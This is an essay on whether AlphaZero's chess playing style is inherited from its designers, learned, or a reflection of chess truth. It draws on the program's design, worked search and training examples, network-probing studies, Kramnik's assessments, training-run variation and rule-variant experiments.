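# Do AlphaZero's playing preferences belong to its designers?

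## What AlphaZero's designers specified and what they left to learning

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in December 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing millions of games against itself. DeepMind's engineers gave it the rules and a score at the end of each game, but no examples of human play. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018), the full account of the program, reports a 1,000-game chess match in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 against Stockfish, the champion program of 2016.

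Players who studied AlphaZero's games noticed its great strength and a recognisable way of playing. It would give up a pawn or a piece early for an advantage that arrived many moves later. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) quoted the grandmaster Matthew Sadler in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the results. Sadler found the same way of playing across a very wide range of positions and openings. A playing preference is a stable tendency to choose one kind of move or position over another, and a player's style is the overall pattern of these preferences. AlphaZero came to favour certain kinds of chess even though its only feedback was who had won.

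AlphaZero's playing preferences may be inherited from its designers. They set the goal of winning, so whatever the program favours in pursuit of that goal comes from them, much as a word on a page gets its meaning from its writer. The preferences may instead be learned, and so the system's own, since they arose in training and no person held them first. Or observers may be projecting preferences onto a mechanism that has none. Each answer depends on what DeepMind's engineers put into the program, which is unusually well documented.

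### Engines with hand-written values

Most chess programs before AlphaZero had two parts. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, describes a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function, which assigns a number to each position where the search stops. A program needs the evaluation function because it can rarely search to the end of a game. Plaat traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

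In the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played in 2017, people had written the evaluation function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give its form as a weighted sum:

v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a programmer-defined feature of the position, such as material, piece mobility, pawn structure, king safety or possession of both bishops. Each w is the weight of that feature in the total. If the weights make a knight worth three pawns, the engine will give up a knight for four pawns whenever the other terms cancel out.

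To find out where a preference in an engine of this kind came from, one can look for the number in the source code. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes a 2008 game in which the engine Rybka, ahead on material in a blocked position, avoided a draw by repetition, misjudged the position and lost to the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Klein also retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder and once asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its moves, because he needed a rule he could program. The player could only reply that one just doesn't play like that. Hand-written evaluation captures little of human judgement beyond what people can put into words.

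Even in these engines, people did not set every value. Stockfish's weights were tuned partly by hand and partly automatically. Silver and colleagues also mention a program by Beal and Smith that started from random numbers and learned the values of the pieces from its own games. But Beal and Smith still chose piece values as the thing to learn, whereas AlphaZero has no list of features to value.

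### From the board to a move

AlphaZero uses a neural network instead of the weighted sum. This is a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Silver and colleagues write it as (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position on the board.

AlphaZero's network receives the position as a stack of 119 grids, each eight squares by eight. For each of the last eight positions, twelve grids mark where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, and two record repetitions. The other seven grids give the side to move, castling rights and two move counters, and none of the 119 marks weak pawns or an exposed king.

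AlphaZero's neural network produces two outputs. The move prior, p, is a probability for each legal move before any search. The value estimate, v, predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Both outputs are useless at the start of training because the network's parameters are random.

AlphaZero then looks ahead by tree search (in full, Monte Carlo tree search), a procedure that combines move priors and value estimates to choose a move. During training it runs 800 simulations for every move. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations. At every position along the way it takes the move with the highest score on this formula, which *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias* sets out in full:

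Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, from the point of view of the player to move. P is the move prior. N counts how often simulations have chosen any move from this position, and n counts how often they chose this one. The constant c, which people set, determines the weight of the second term relative to the first. The search tries moves with high priors early. As n grows, the second term shrinks, and the search keeps choosing the move only if its Q stays high.

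When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates its value, v. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result instead. It includes this value in the average for every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. After 800 simulations, the program calculates π, the share of visits that each move received at the root of the tree. In match play, it chooses the most visited move.

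Training uses self-play, in which the program generates its own games by playing both sides. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, explain how their training setup kept those games varied: for the first thirty half-moves the program picked moves at random in proportion to their visits, and after that it played the most visited one. When a game ends, the rules yield the outcome signal z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. This is the only feedback from the game. Training then adjusts the parameters, θ, to reduce the loss

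(z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the value estimate is far from the game's result. The second is large when the move prior differs from the shares the search produced. The third is a small penalty on large parameters, a standard way to avoid fitting the training games too closely (regularisation). The updated network then plays the next games. Its better estimates make the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better targets.

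### One position through the loop

In an invented middlegame position, White can win a pawn, move a rook to an open file and leave the pawn alone, or retreat. In this example, c is 1.5 and 100 simulations have run, so √N is 10.

| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Average Q | Score | Visits after 800 | Share π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | 0.60 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 150 | 0.19 |
| Activate the rook | 0.30 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 640 | 0.80 |
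| Retreat | 0.10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.01 |

The network initially gave taking the pawn the highest probability, 60 per cent. But the positions after the rook move have been evaluated as better, and the rook move's score is now 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.30 × 10/31, or about 0.40, so the next simulation follows that move. If the averages stay the same, most of the remaining simulations will too, and the rook move will end with four fifths of all visits. Silver and colleagues show an example from the 2018 match, in which AlphaZero's search examined one pawn advance, c6, before settling on another, d5.

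Suppose that White plays the rook move and wins, and that the network's value estimate for the position was 0.10. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81. A draw would have made it 0.01 and a defeat 1.21. The second term is about 1.09 and would fall to about 0.55 if the prior matched the visit shares exactly. The training step therefore pushes the value estimate up from 0.10 and the prior for the rook move up from 0.30 towards 0.80.

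One game hardly changes the network, since each training step averages over 4,096 positions. AlphaZero's chess training ran for 700,000 steps and 44 million games. If the side with an active rook keeps winning more often than the side with an extra pawn in positions like this one, the value estimate comes to reflect that, and later searches start from a prior that favours the active rook. This is a playing preference, though no line of code mentions rooks on open files.

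AlphaZero trains its value estimate to predict the game's result, z, and its move prior to match how often the search visited each move. Because z does not appear in the prior's part of the loss, a heavily visited move gains probability even when the player goes on to lose. If the prior favors a bad move, that preference therefore disappears only after the value estimates have changed enough to direct the search to other moves.

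### What people chose

The settings below are for chess. The description of the network comes from McGrath and colleagues, the share of noise from *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias*, and the rest from the 2017 paper.

| Component | What the designers fixed |
|---|---|
| Rules | Legal moves, the end of the game and its scoring, all available to the search |
| Outcome signal | +1, 0 or −1; games that exceed a maximum length count as draws |
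| Encoding | 119 input grids; 4,672 possible move codes, with illegal moves set to zero |
| Network | Convolutional, with 20 blocks of layers and 256 filters per layer |
| Search | The formula above, with 800 simulations per move in training |
| Exploration noise | Random numbers that make up a quarter of the prior at the root of the tree |
| Training | The loss, the batch size, the number of steps, and a learning rate that falls from 0.2 to 0.0002 |

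Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge they used: the grid shape of the board, the rules, the typical number of legal moves (to scale the noise) and the cap on game length. The list does not include piece values, any principle about kings, pawns or the centre, or the opening book and table of solved endgames that Stockfish had. AlphaZero still played all twelve of the most popular human openings in self-play.

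The designers knew what they were leaving out of AlphaZero's input. One of them, Matthew Lai, had earlier built Giraffe, a chess program whose neural network received maps of piece mobility and of attacked and defended squares. AlphaZero receives no such maps.

DeepMind had tuned the settings for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go, and AlphaZero reused them for all three games, apart from the exploration noise and the schedule of learning rates. Nobody adjusted them to obtain a particular kind of chess, and settings chosen for Go are unlikely to encode a preference about chess pieces.

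Of the designers' choices, the outcome signal comes closest to a preference about play. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which suits a game without draws. For AlphaZero, the designers switched to the expected result and scored a draw as 0, midway between a win and a loss. This makes a certain draw worth the same as an even gamble between winning and losing, so the designers' scoring made AlphaZero's training target neutral about risk. If they had scored a draw as −0.5, the same program would have been trained to favor the gamble. The signal makes few other distinctions. A win with an extra queen counts the same as a win with an extra pawn, and a win in 25 moves counts the same as a win in 125.

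The random seed is another input, but it belongs in neither column of the table. It is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run: the starting parameters, the noise and the sampled moves. If two runs differ only in their seed, the designers' settings alone cannot explain a difference between the results. Silver and colleagues found that independent runs reached similar strength, but this does not show whether they played in the same way. McGrath and colleagues examined a second run and found that the network came to represent human chess concepts in a very consistent order and manner.

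### Was it a blank slate?

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) rejects DeepMind's description of AlphaZero's learning as *tabula rasa*. He treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in forms of representation, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three, but DeepMind's board-game programs have some of each. Programmers wrote the tree search and supplied the board and the rules. They also arranged the convolutional layers, which let a network recognise a pattern wherever it occurs on the board. Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no rules or tree search and worked from little more than the pixels on the screen. He infers that the board-game programs owe part of their strength to the extra structure.

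Marcus describes the program correctly, and DeepMind's list of domain knowledge supports him, but one of his examples is now weaker. He counts AlphaGo Zero's method of exploiting the symmetry of the Go board as a built-in part. AlphaZero dropped that method for all games, including Go, and still won 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

Marcus's argument concerns the capacity to learn chess, which does not by itself include any preference within chess. Tree search and convolution do not rank a bishop above a knight, and the same machinery learned Go, which has neither piece. If the sign of the outcome signal were reversed, the system would learn to lose, favouring exposed kings and abandoned pieces. Marcus himself suggests that it might need retraining from scratch to play for a different goal, such as losing. If so, the learned preferences are closely tied to the goal that people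 chose, which supports the case for inheritance more than anything he says about convolution.

Built-in structure might influence AlphaZero's style without specifying it. Marcus cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that every learning system generalises in some particular way, depending on the algorithm it starts with. AlphaZero's search could plausibly have such an influence. Stockfish's alpha-beta search judges a move by the opponent's best reply, whereas AlphaZero's search averages its estimates over many replies. In a short search, averaging could overrate a sacrifice that leaves the opponent one good answer among many bad ones. One could test whether this accounts for any of AlphaZero's sacrifices by training programs with different search rules and comparing their play. If it does, those sacrifices would result from a decision by DeepMind's engineers, but the engineers chose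 averaging because it tends to cancel out the network's errors, not because they wanted AlphaZero to sacrifice more.

### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but volunteers rebuilt the method as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose networks outsiders can inspect. Leela first appeared in January 2018. In 2019 it beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, becoming the first neural-network engine to win the event.

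Stockfish has since regained the lead, and Leela in 2026 is a strong engine a little below the top. My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) records Stockfish's win over Leela in September 2025, with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws. In the following season Leela played in the top division but missed the final, where Stockfish beat Reckless, a newer engine, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Blass (2026), in the forum post *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, says Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in each of the six finals before that one.

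Stockfish now pairs its alpha-beta search with a small neural network, a combination that Klein called the strongest available in 2022. The contrast between written and learned values therefore no longer holds for the Stockfish that leads today, though it did for the version AlphaZero beat.

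## AlphaZero's playing style and how it has been measured

*Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) gives the fullest description of AlphaZero's chess. Matthew Sadler is the grandmaster whose remarks appeared in DeepMind's announcement, and Natasha Regan is a women's international master. DeepMind gave them unpublished games and evaluations, ran test positions for them and let them question its engineers. Researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain later examined AlphaZero's network and compared separate training runs.

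### What players saw

Chess players roughly measure material, the total worth of each side's pieces, by counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A sacrifice gives up material on purpose, usually for a return the player can calculate, such as checkmate in a few moves. AlphaZero often sacrificed when no such return was in view. It gave up pawns to open lines for its own pieces or to leave the opponent's pieces with nowhere useful to go. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), David Silver, who led the research, describes an extreme case in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth, while Stockfish evaluated the position as an easy win for Stockfish.

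Many of these sacrifices helped AlphaZero attack the enemy king. Sadler and Regan found that it frequently pushed a rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board, until it stood close to that king. Silver and colleagues report that Sadler told DeepMind that AlphaZero's pieces "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power". He also thought that AlphaZero made its own pieces more mobile and its opponent's less so. In one endgame, AlphaZero gave away an advanced pawn that he considered one of its strongest assets, and then shut White's king into a corner.

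Other strong players learned to recognise the style. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said after a tournament game that he had asked himself during play how AlphaZero would have handled the position. *Book Review: Game Changer, My Book of the Year*, on Chess.com, quotes his answer that AlphaZero would have advanced its f-pawn twice and then slowly brought up the pawns beside it. Carlsen could extend the style to a position AlphaZero had never faced, which suggests that the style follows a regular pattern, though a guess made during a game is not a proper test of that.

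### A game against Stockfish

AlphaZero had White in a 2017 game that Sadler and Regan call "Risky rooks". The Spectator's *Game changer* (2019) prints all of its moves.

AlphaZero offered a pawn on move 6, and two moves later Black was a pawn ahead. Rooks usually stay at the back until late in a game, because less valuable pieces can chase them away. By move 29 AlphaZero had placed both of its rooks on the sixth of the board's eight rows, in Black's half. AlphaZero had no immediate win, but Black's pieces had very little room. AlphaZero then advanced a pawn along the edge of the board, and it reached the sixth row on move 42. There the pawn guarded the square directly in front of Black's king.

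On move 44 Black's queen took another pawn. AlphaZero attacked the queen with a rook, and the queen retreated to the corner beside its own king. Sadler's engines also chose this strange-looking retreat when he let them analyse for six hours or more. Black's only active piece was now a knight, and on move 47 AlphaZero gave up a rook to remove it. That left AlphaZero four points behind by the usual count, with a queen, a rook, a bishop and four pawns (21 points) against a queen, two rooks and six pawns (25 points).

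The count was misleading because Black's queen no longer took part in the game. AlphaZero's remaining rook stood near the corner, protected by its queen. By move 50 Black's king had no legal move, and Black's queen could move only to squares where AlphaZero would capture it. AlphaZero brought up another pawn to support the rook, which freed its queen to capture an undefended pawn on the other side of the board. Black eventually gave up its queen for the rook and resigned on move 60.

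Matthew Lai, who built Giraffe, offered Sadler and Regan an explanation for this kind of play. Programmers have long known that mobility and attacking chances matter, but a hand-written engine applies these features to nearly every position, relevant or not, so it has to give them low weights. A neural network can weight mobility heavily in positions where it decides the game and very little elsewhere. Lai added that AlphaZero maximises its expected score, so it has less reason to keep the material balanced.

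Sadler and Regan chose their games to illustrate themes, and most of these games were against the same opponent, Stockfish. Stockfish's own moves were part of the reason its queen ended up in the corner. The examples show that AlphaZero could win this way, and Sadler's wide reading of its games makes it likely that it often did. Measuring how much more often it sacrificed than other engines would require counts over all of its games and a baseline.

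### Human concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's style inside its network. They started with 209 chess concepts that they could compute from a position. Ninety-three, including material, mobility, king safety and threats, came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8. They wrote the other 116 themselves, which cover simpler facts, such as whether a side has both bishops or can capture the enemy queen.

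They then tested whether the network's internal numbers contained information about each concept. They ran positions from 100,000 human games through the network and recorded every layer's output. For each layer they fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of those outputs, using up to 100,000 positions. They scored the probes on other positions, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. They repeated this for networks saved at many points in training.

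Most scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues report in the first version of their paper that probes on the tenth of the twenty layers predicted Stockfish's total evaluation with a score above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onwards. AlphaZero had never received that evaluation. The same probes did much worse on the raw input and on an untrained network, so training must have made the information easier to extract.

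A successful probe does not establish a preference, because a network could register that White has two bishops without valuing them. McGrath and colleagues also warn that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Some apparent disagreements between AlphaZero and Stockfish come from differences in how they search, not in what they prefer. In each of the twelve positions where the probe's prediction was most favourable to White relative to Stockfish's evaluation, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function need not anticipate the recapture because its search follows exchanges to the end, whereas AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its value estimate has to account for the moves that follow.

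The choice of concepts also limits what the probes can detect. A later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, argues that reading the program's games through human ideas restricts what people can find in them. When McGrath and colleagues used a method that required no list of concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns it extracted from the later layers. If part of AlphaZero's style depends on features that players have no words for, probes for human concepts would miss it.

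### What the value estimate rewards

To get closer to preferences, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value estimate itself from human concepts. They fitted the formula

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here each c is the score of a concept in the position, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to +1. Because the concepts are on a common scale, a larger weight means the value estimate depends more heavily on that concept. The researchers treated the weights as a stand-in for AlphaZero's style.

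At the start of training, no concept had a weight distinguishable from zero. Material and space (room behind one's own pawns) gained one first, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights became substantial only from 32,000 steps. Material remained important, though ChessBase notes in its article on the research that the weight of material declined later in training as that of king safety rose. The trend fits the games that Sadler and Regan describe, in which AlphaZero gave up pawns for mobility and an exposed enemy king.

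McGrath and colleagues also predicted the value estimate from piece counts alone, and found that the worth of each piece relative to a pawn approached the conventional figures after 128,000 training steps. This seems to conflict with Sadler's impression that AlphaZero placed less value on material, but both can be true because the fitted weights are averages over many positions. A rook may be worth about five pawns on average but much less in a position where it has no open line. The averages also come from positions in human games, which may contain few of the situations where AlphaZero sacrificed material. Fitting the same formula to positions from AlphaZero's own games, and to other engines for comparison, could make the method more informative.

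### Kramnik's assessment

McGrath and colleagues also asked Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, to judge how AlphaZero's play changed during training. They saved the network at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps of a single run and had consecutive versions play each other. Kramnik studied 100 games from each of the three pairings and gave his opinion before he saw the measurements.

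The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier version evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The version from 64,000 steps then beat the one from 32,000 by 79 wins to 1. He saw king safety as the main difference between these two. The weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks.

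Kramnik found that AlphaZero became better at telling sound attacks from unsound ones between 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. The later version sometimes accepted material that the earlier one sacrificed, defended well and won with the extra pieces. It won 52 of these games and lost 8. AlphaZero was therefore already willing to sacrifice by 64,000 steps, and further training made it more selective. The same training that produced the sacrifices also penalised those that failed, which complicates any account of the style as a fixed taste for attack.

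Kramnik's view that AlphaZero learned about material before king safety agrees with the fitted weights. He also suspected that it learned tactics (short forcing sequences) before positional play, which depends on slower plans. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the researchers ran 1,000 games from each set for each pair of versions. From 32,000 to 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system, in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123. The gains were larger in the sharp openings, as he expected, but the differences are small, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence.

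### Four runs and the Ruy Lopez

Kramnik's games all came from one training run, so they cannot show which features of the style would reappear if DeepMind trained AlphaZero again. McGrath and colleagues compared opening play across four training runs that started from different random seeds and found many cases in which the preferred moves differed between runs.

Their detailed example is the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks a black knight on the third move. Black has two main replies. The traditional one, 3...a6, pushes a pawn to challenge the bishop. The other, 3...Nf6, known as the Berlin defence, attacks a white pawn instead. Theorists long thought the Berlin slightly worse, but Kramnik championed it at the highest level, and many experts now consider the two replies equally good.

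The table gives the move priors after one million training steps. The last row adds the first two.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| 3...Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 3...a6 and 3...Nf6 together | 94.7% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Two runs strongly favoured 3...a6 and two the Berlin. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the moves, and they take the split as further evidence that neither gives a clear advantage. In every run, the two replies together received about 94 per cent of the probability, while 3...Bc5 received about 1 per cent. Since the designers' settings did not favour either reply, the choice between them seems to have depended on chance differences between runs.

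Much else was stable besides the order in which concepts emerged in the network. The fitted piece values and concept weights came from three seeds. In all three runs that the researchers followed from the first move, AlphaZero began with nearly equal probabilities for White's twenty possible opening moves and then narrowed them down. The spread, measured in bits, with higher numbers meaning a more even distribution, fell from 4.32 to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02, roughly the spread of seven or eight equally likely moves. The spread in recorded human play rose, from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone opened with the king's pawn, to 1.87 in top-level games at the end of the twentieth century.

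These figures describe the network's priors in openings, and the full program might choose another move after its search. McGrath and colleagues do not report whether different seeds produced different rates of sacrifice or different ways of attacking a king, so the best-known part of AlphaZero's style has not had the same test. One experiment suggests that such variation is possible. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a group of AlphaZero players that came to differ in where they castled, how they arranged their pawns and which opening moves they preferred. Unlike the four runs, these players received an extra reward for reaching positions the others did not.

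### How an arbitrary preference can persist

The search formula suggests why a run need not give the two replies about equal probability, even if they are about equally good. The simplified derivation below considers only two moves and does not come from McGrath and colleagues.

Because each visit lowers a move's score, the scores of the two moves tend to become equal over a long search. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the same balance. It can be written as

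Q₁ + c · P₁ · √N / (1 + n₁) = Q₂ + c · P₂ · √N / (1 + n₂)

When the two moves have the same average value, Q₁ and Q₂ cancel out, as do c and √N. This leaves

(1 + n₁) / (1 + n₂) = P₁ / P₂

The visits therefore divide almost exactly in proportion to the priors. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4 and 800 simulations, the first move receives about 480 visits and the second about 320. Training then adjusts the prior towards these visit shares, which it already matches. The loss doesn't reward an even split, so a preference between two equally good moves can survive repeated updates. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) supports this more generally by interpreting AlphaZero's visit shares as an approximate compromise between choosing high-value moves and staying close to the prior.

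A small difference in value changes which move gets more visits. Suppose Q is 0.02 higher for the second move, which is one percentage point of expected score. With c at 1.25, the starting value in the settings that a member of DeepMind's team posted in the forum thread *Alphazero news*, the first move gets about 389 visits and the second about 411, although the prior favoured the first. The next table repeats the calculation, assuming that the prior comes to match the visit shares each time and that the difference in Q stays at 0.02.

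| Round | Prior, first move | Prior, second move | Visits, first move | Visits, second move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 389 | 411 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 304 | 496 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 229 | 571 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 168 | 632 |

After four rounds the second move's prior has nearly doubled, from 0.40 to 0.79. If the gap then disappeared, the prior would stay near 0.79. So a brief accident early in training, such as a streak of wins with one reply, could leave a strong preference behind. That would fit McGrath and colleagues' observation that the preference in the Ruy Lopez developed rapidly and early.

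A lasting gap in value in favour of the neglected move would eventually reverse the preference, and a large gap does so within a single search. Sadler and Regan print AlphaZero's early calculations for one move of a game against Stockfish. The move with the highest prior, 30 per cent, had an expected score of 0.60, while a pawn advance with a prior of only 10 per cent had an expected score of 0.87. On the scale AlphaZero uses in training, this gap is 0.54, or 27 times the one in the table. The derivation therefore applies only to moves that AlphaZero estimates to be nearly equal in value.

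The derivation also leaves out the exploration noise, which on average treats all legal moves alike and so weakens lopsided preferences. Black has thirty legal moves in the Ruy Lopez position. If the other 28 attract few visits, a split of 90 to 10 between two equally valued replies would become about 89 to 11 after one round, and the preference would fade over many rounds. A value advantage of only a few thousandths for the favoured reply would be enough to maintain the preference. Training might have produced this advantage in each run, because a network that mostly trains on Berlin positions may learn to play them slightly better than the alternatives. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the value estimates for both replies across the four runs.

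Small errors in those estimates would be slow to correct. Lai told Sadler and Regan that 70 to 80 per cent of self-play games ended in draws by the end of training. If three quarters of games are drawn, it takes about 5,000 games with each reply to distinguish a gap of 0.02 from chance with reasonable confidence. A run that gives 3...a6 a prior of 2 per cent will seldom play it, so evidence in its favour would accumulate slowly.

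## Whether the style is a set of beliefs about chess or a set of preferences

A player who keeps choosing active pieces may do so because they correctly believe that active pieces win. AlphaZero's apparent preferences could all be of this kind. Its designers gave it the aim of winning, and through training it came to predict accurately how to win. On this reading, its style is knowledge about chess, and little in it has to be attributed to the designers or anyone else as a preference.

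Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, so a person who finds a mismatch should change the belief. When a desire does not match the world, the person tries to change the world instead. The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, and Thompson (1998) retells it in *Intention*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper would change what is in the basket to match his own list.

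### Belief-like and desire-like parts

AlphaZero's value estimate resembles the detective's list. After each game, training moves the estimate towards the result and never alters the result to suit the estimate. The rule that selects moves resembles the shopper, because it uses the estimates to bring about positions with high values.

One of these two parts can change without the other. In the invented position from the first section, White could take a pawn (average value 0.10), activate a rook (0.25) or retreat (−0.10). Suppose a programmer leaves the trained network alone and reverses the sign of Q for White's choice of move in that position. If the averages stay the same, the retreat now gets about 640 of the 800 visits, as many as the rook move did before, and White plays it. The network still predicts that activating the rook is best for White, but the program now uses that prediction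 to avoid the move, much as a parent can use knowledge of chess to lose to a child on purpose.

The philosopher Michael Smith turned the metaphor into a test. A belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that it is false, whereas a desire tends to persist and lead its holder to try to make it come true. By this test, the value estimate behaves like a belief during training, when game results correct it. In a match the network's parameters no longer change, so no number of defeats would correct the estimate. It still isn't a desire, because AlphaZero doesn't try to make it come true. When the estimate is −0.8, meaning that a loss is probable, AlphaZero still looks for the move with the best prospects.

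Sobel and Copp (2001) argue in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that Smith's test misclassifies ordinary cases. Bad results can remove a desire, as when a fair-weather fan stops wanting a football team to win once it starts losing. A belief can also survive contrary evidence, as when a man remains sure that it will not rain while black clouds approach. So if training would remove AlphaZero's liking for an opening that kept losing, that alone does not prove the liking was a belief. Likewise, an opening choice does not become a desire merely because AlphaZero rarely tests the alternatives.

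The move prior is harder to classify. Training adjusts it to match the share of visits the search gave each move, so it is a record, like a belief. But it records the program's own choices, and it then steers the visits in the next search, like a preference. Some philosophers discuss states with both directions of fit, which they call "besires". The prior comes close to being one when it divides the visits between two equally good moves and is then trained on that division.

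Writers on reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward, disagree about learned values in general. De Font Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about a quantity that a mind tries to maximise, which makes learned values look like beliefs. In the forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, by contrast, a separate process keeps adjusting a learner's desires to match the reward. AlphaZero fits the first account better because its value estimate has a factual meaning, namely the expected result of the game.

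### Kasparov's claim about truth

The former world champion Garry Kasparov stated the belief reading most strongly. In his *Science* editorial *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (Kasparov, 2018), he wrote that programs usually reflect the "priorities and prejudices of programmers". Because AlphaZero programs itself, he continued, "I would say that its style reflects the truth". He had seen it favour piece activity over material and choose positions that looked risky to him, and he was pleased that this open, dynamic chess resembled his own.

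If Kasparov is right, the style belongs to chess rather than to AlphaZero's designers, much as the boiling point of water doesn't belong to whoever made the thermometer. But he also warns in the same editorial that learning systems such as AlphaZero will sometimes miss exceptions to their own rules.

His contrast with older engines is fair, since people chose which features the 2017 version of Stockfish used to evaluate positions. But AlphaZero programs itself only within limits that people set, including the score for a draw, which affects how readily it takes risks.

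Researchers can also test the claim. If the style reflects the truth about a game, it should change when the rules change, and strong players should be able to learn from it. Separate training runs should agree, but they split evenly over the Ruy Lopez, which counts against the claim, at least for moves of nearly equal value.

### What happened when the rules changed

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) altered the rules of chess in nine ways and trained AlphaZero from scratch on each version, using the same training settings. They had each program play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move, and fitted a formula that predicted a game's result from the difference in piece counts alone. The table gives the fitted piece values for ordinary chess and four of the variants, with a pawn worth 1.

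| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo: pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also step sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The last two changes make pawns more useful, so every other piece is worth fewer of them. The formula uses the results of games rather than the network's own estimates, so the figures describe what wins under each set of rules when AlphaZero plays both sides. AlphaZero's choices changed with these values. When pawns could step sideways, it frequently exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns, which would usually be a mistake in ordinary chess.

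AlphaZero's openings also changed with the rules. Its move prior assigned 38 per cent to advancing the queen's pawn two squares on the first move in ordinary chess, and 66 per cent under torpedo rules. When pawns could move only one square, it assigned 60 per cent to four pawn moves that together received 13 per cent in ordinary chess.

Even the attacking play depended on the rules. Castling moves the king to safety behind its pawns. Kramnik, who also worked on this study, reports that when the rules forbade castling for the first ten moves, AlphaZero preferred slow, closed positions in which it could castle later, a style he found less attractive. When castling was banned entirely, both kings often remained exposed, and both sides could attack at once. A program with a fixed preference for attacking would presumably have looked for attacks under the ten-move ban too. AlphaZero seems to have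 attacked when attacking improved its chances of winning, as Kasparov's view predicts.

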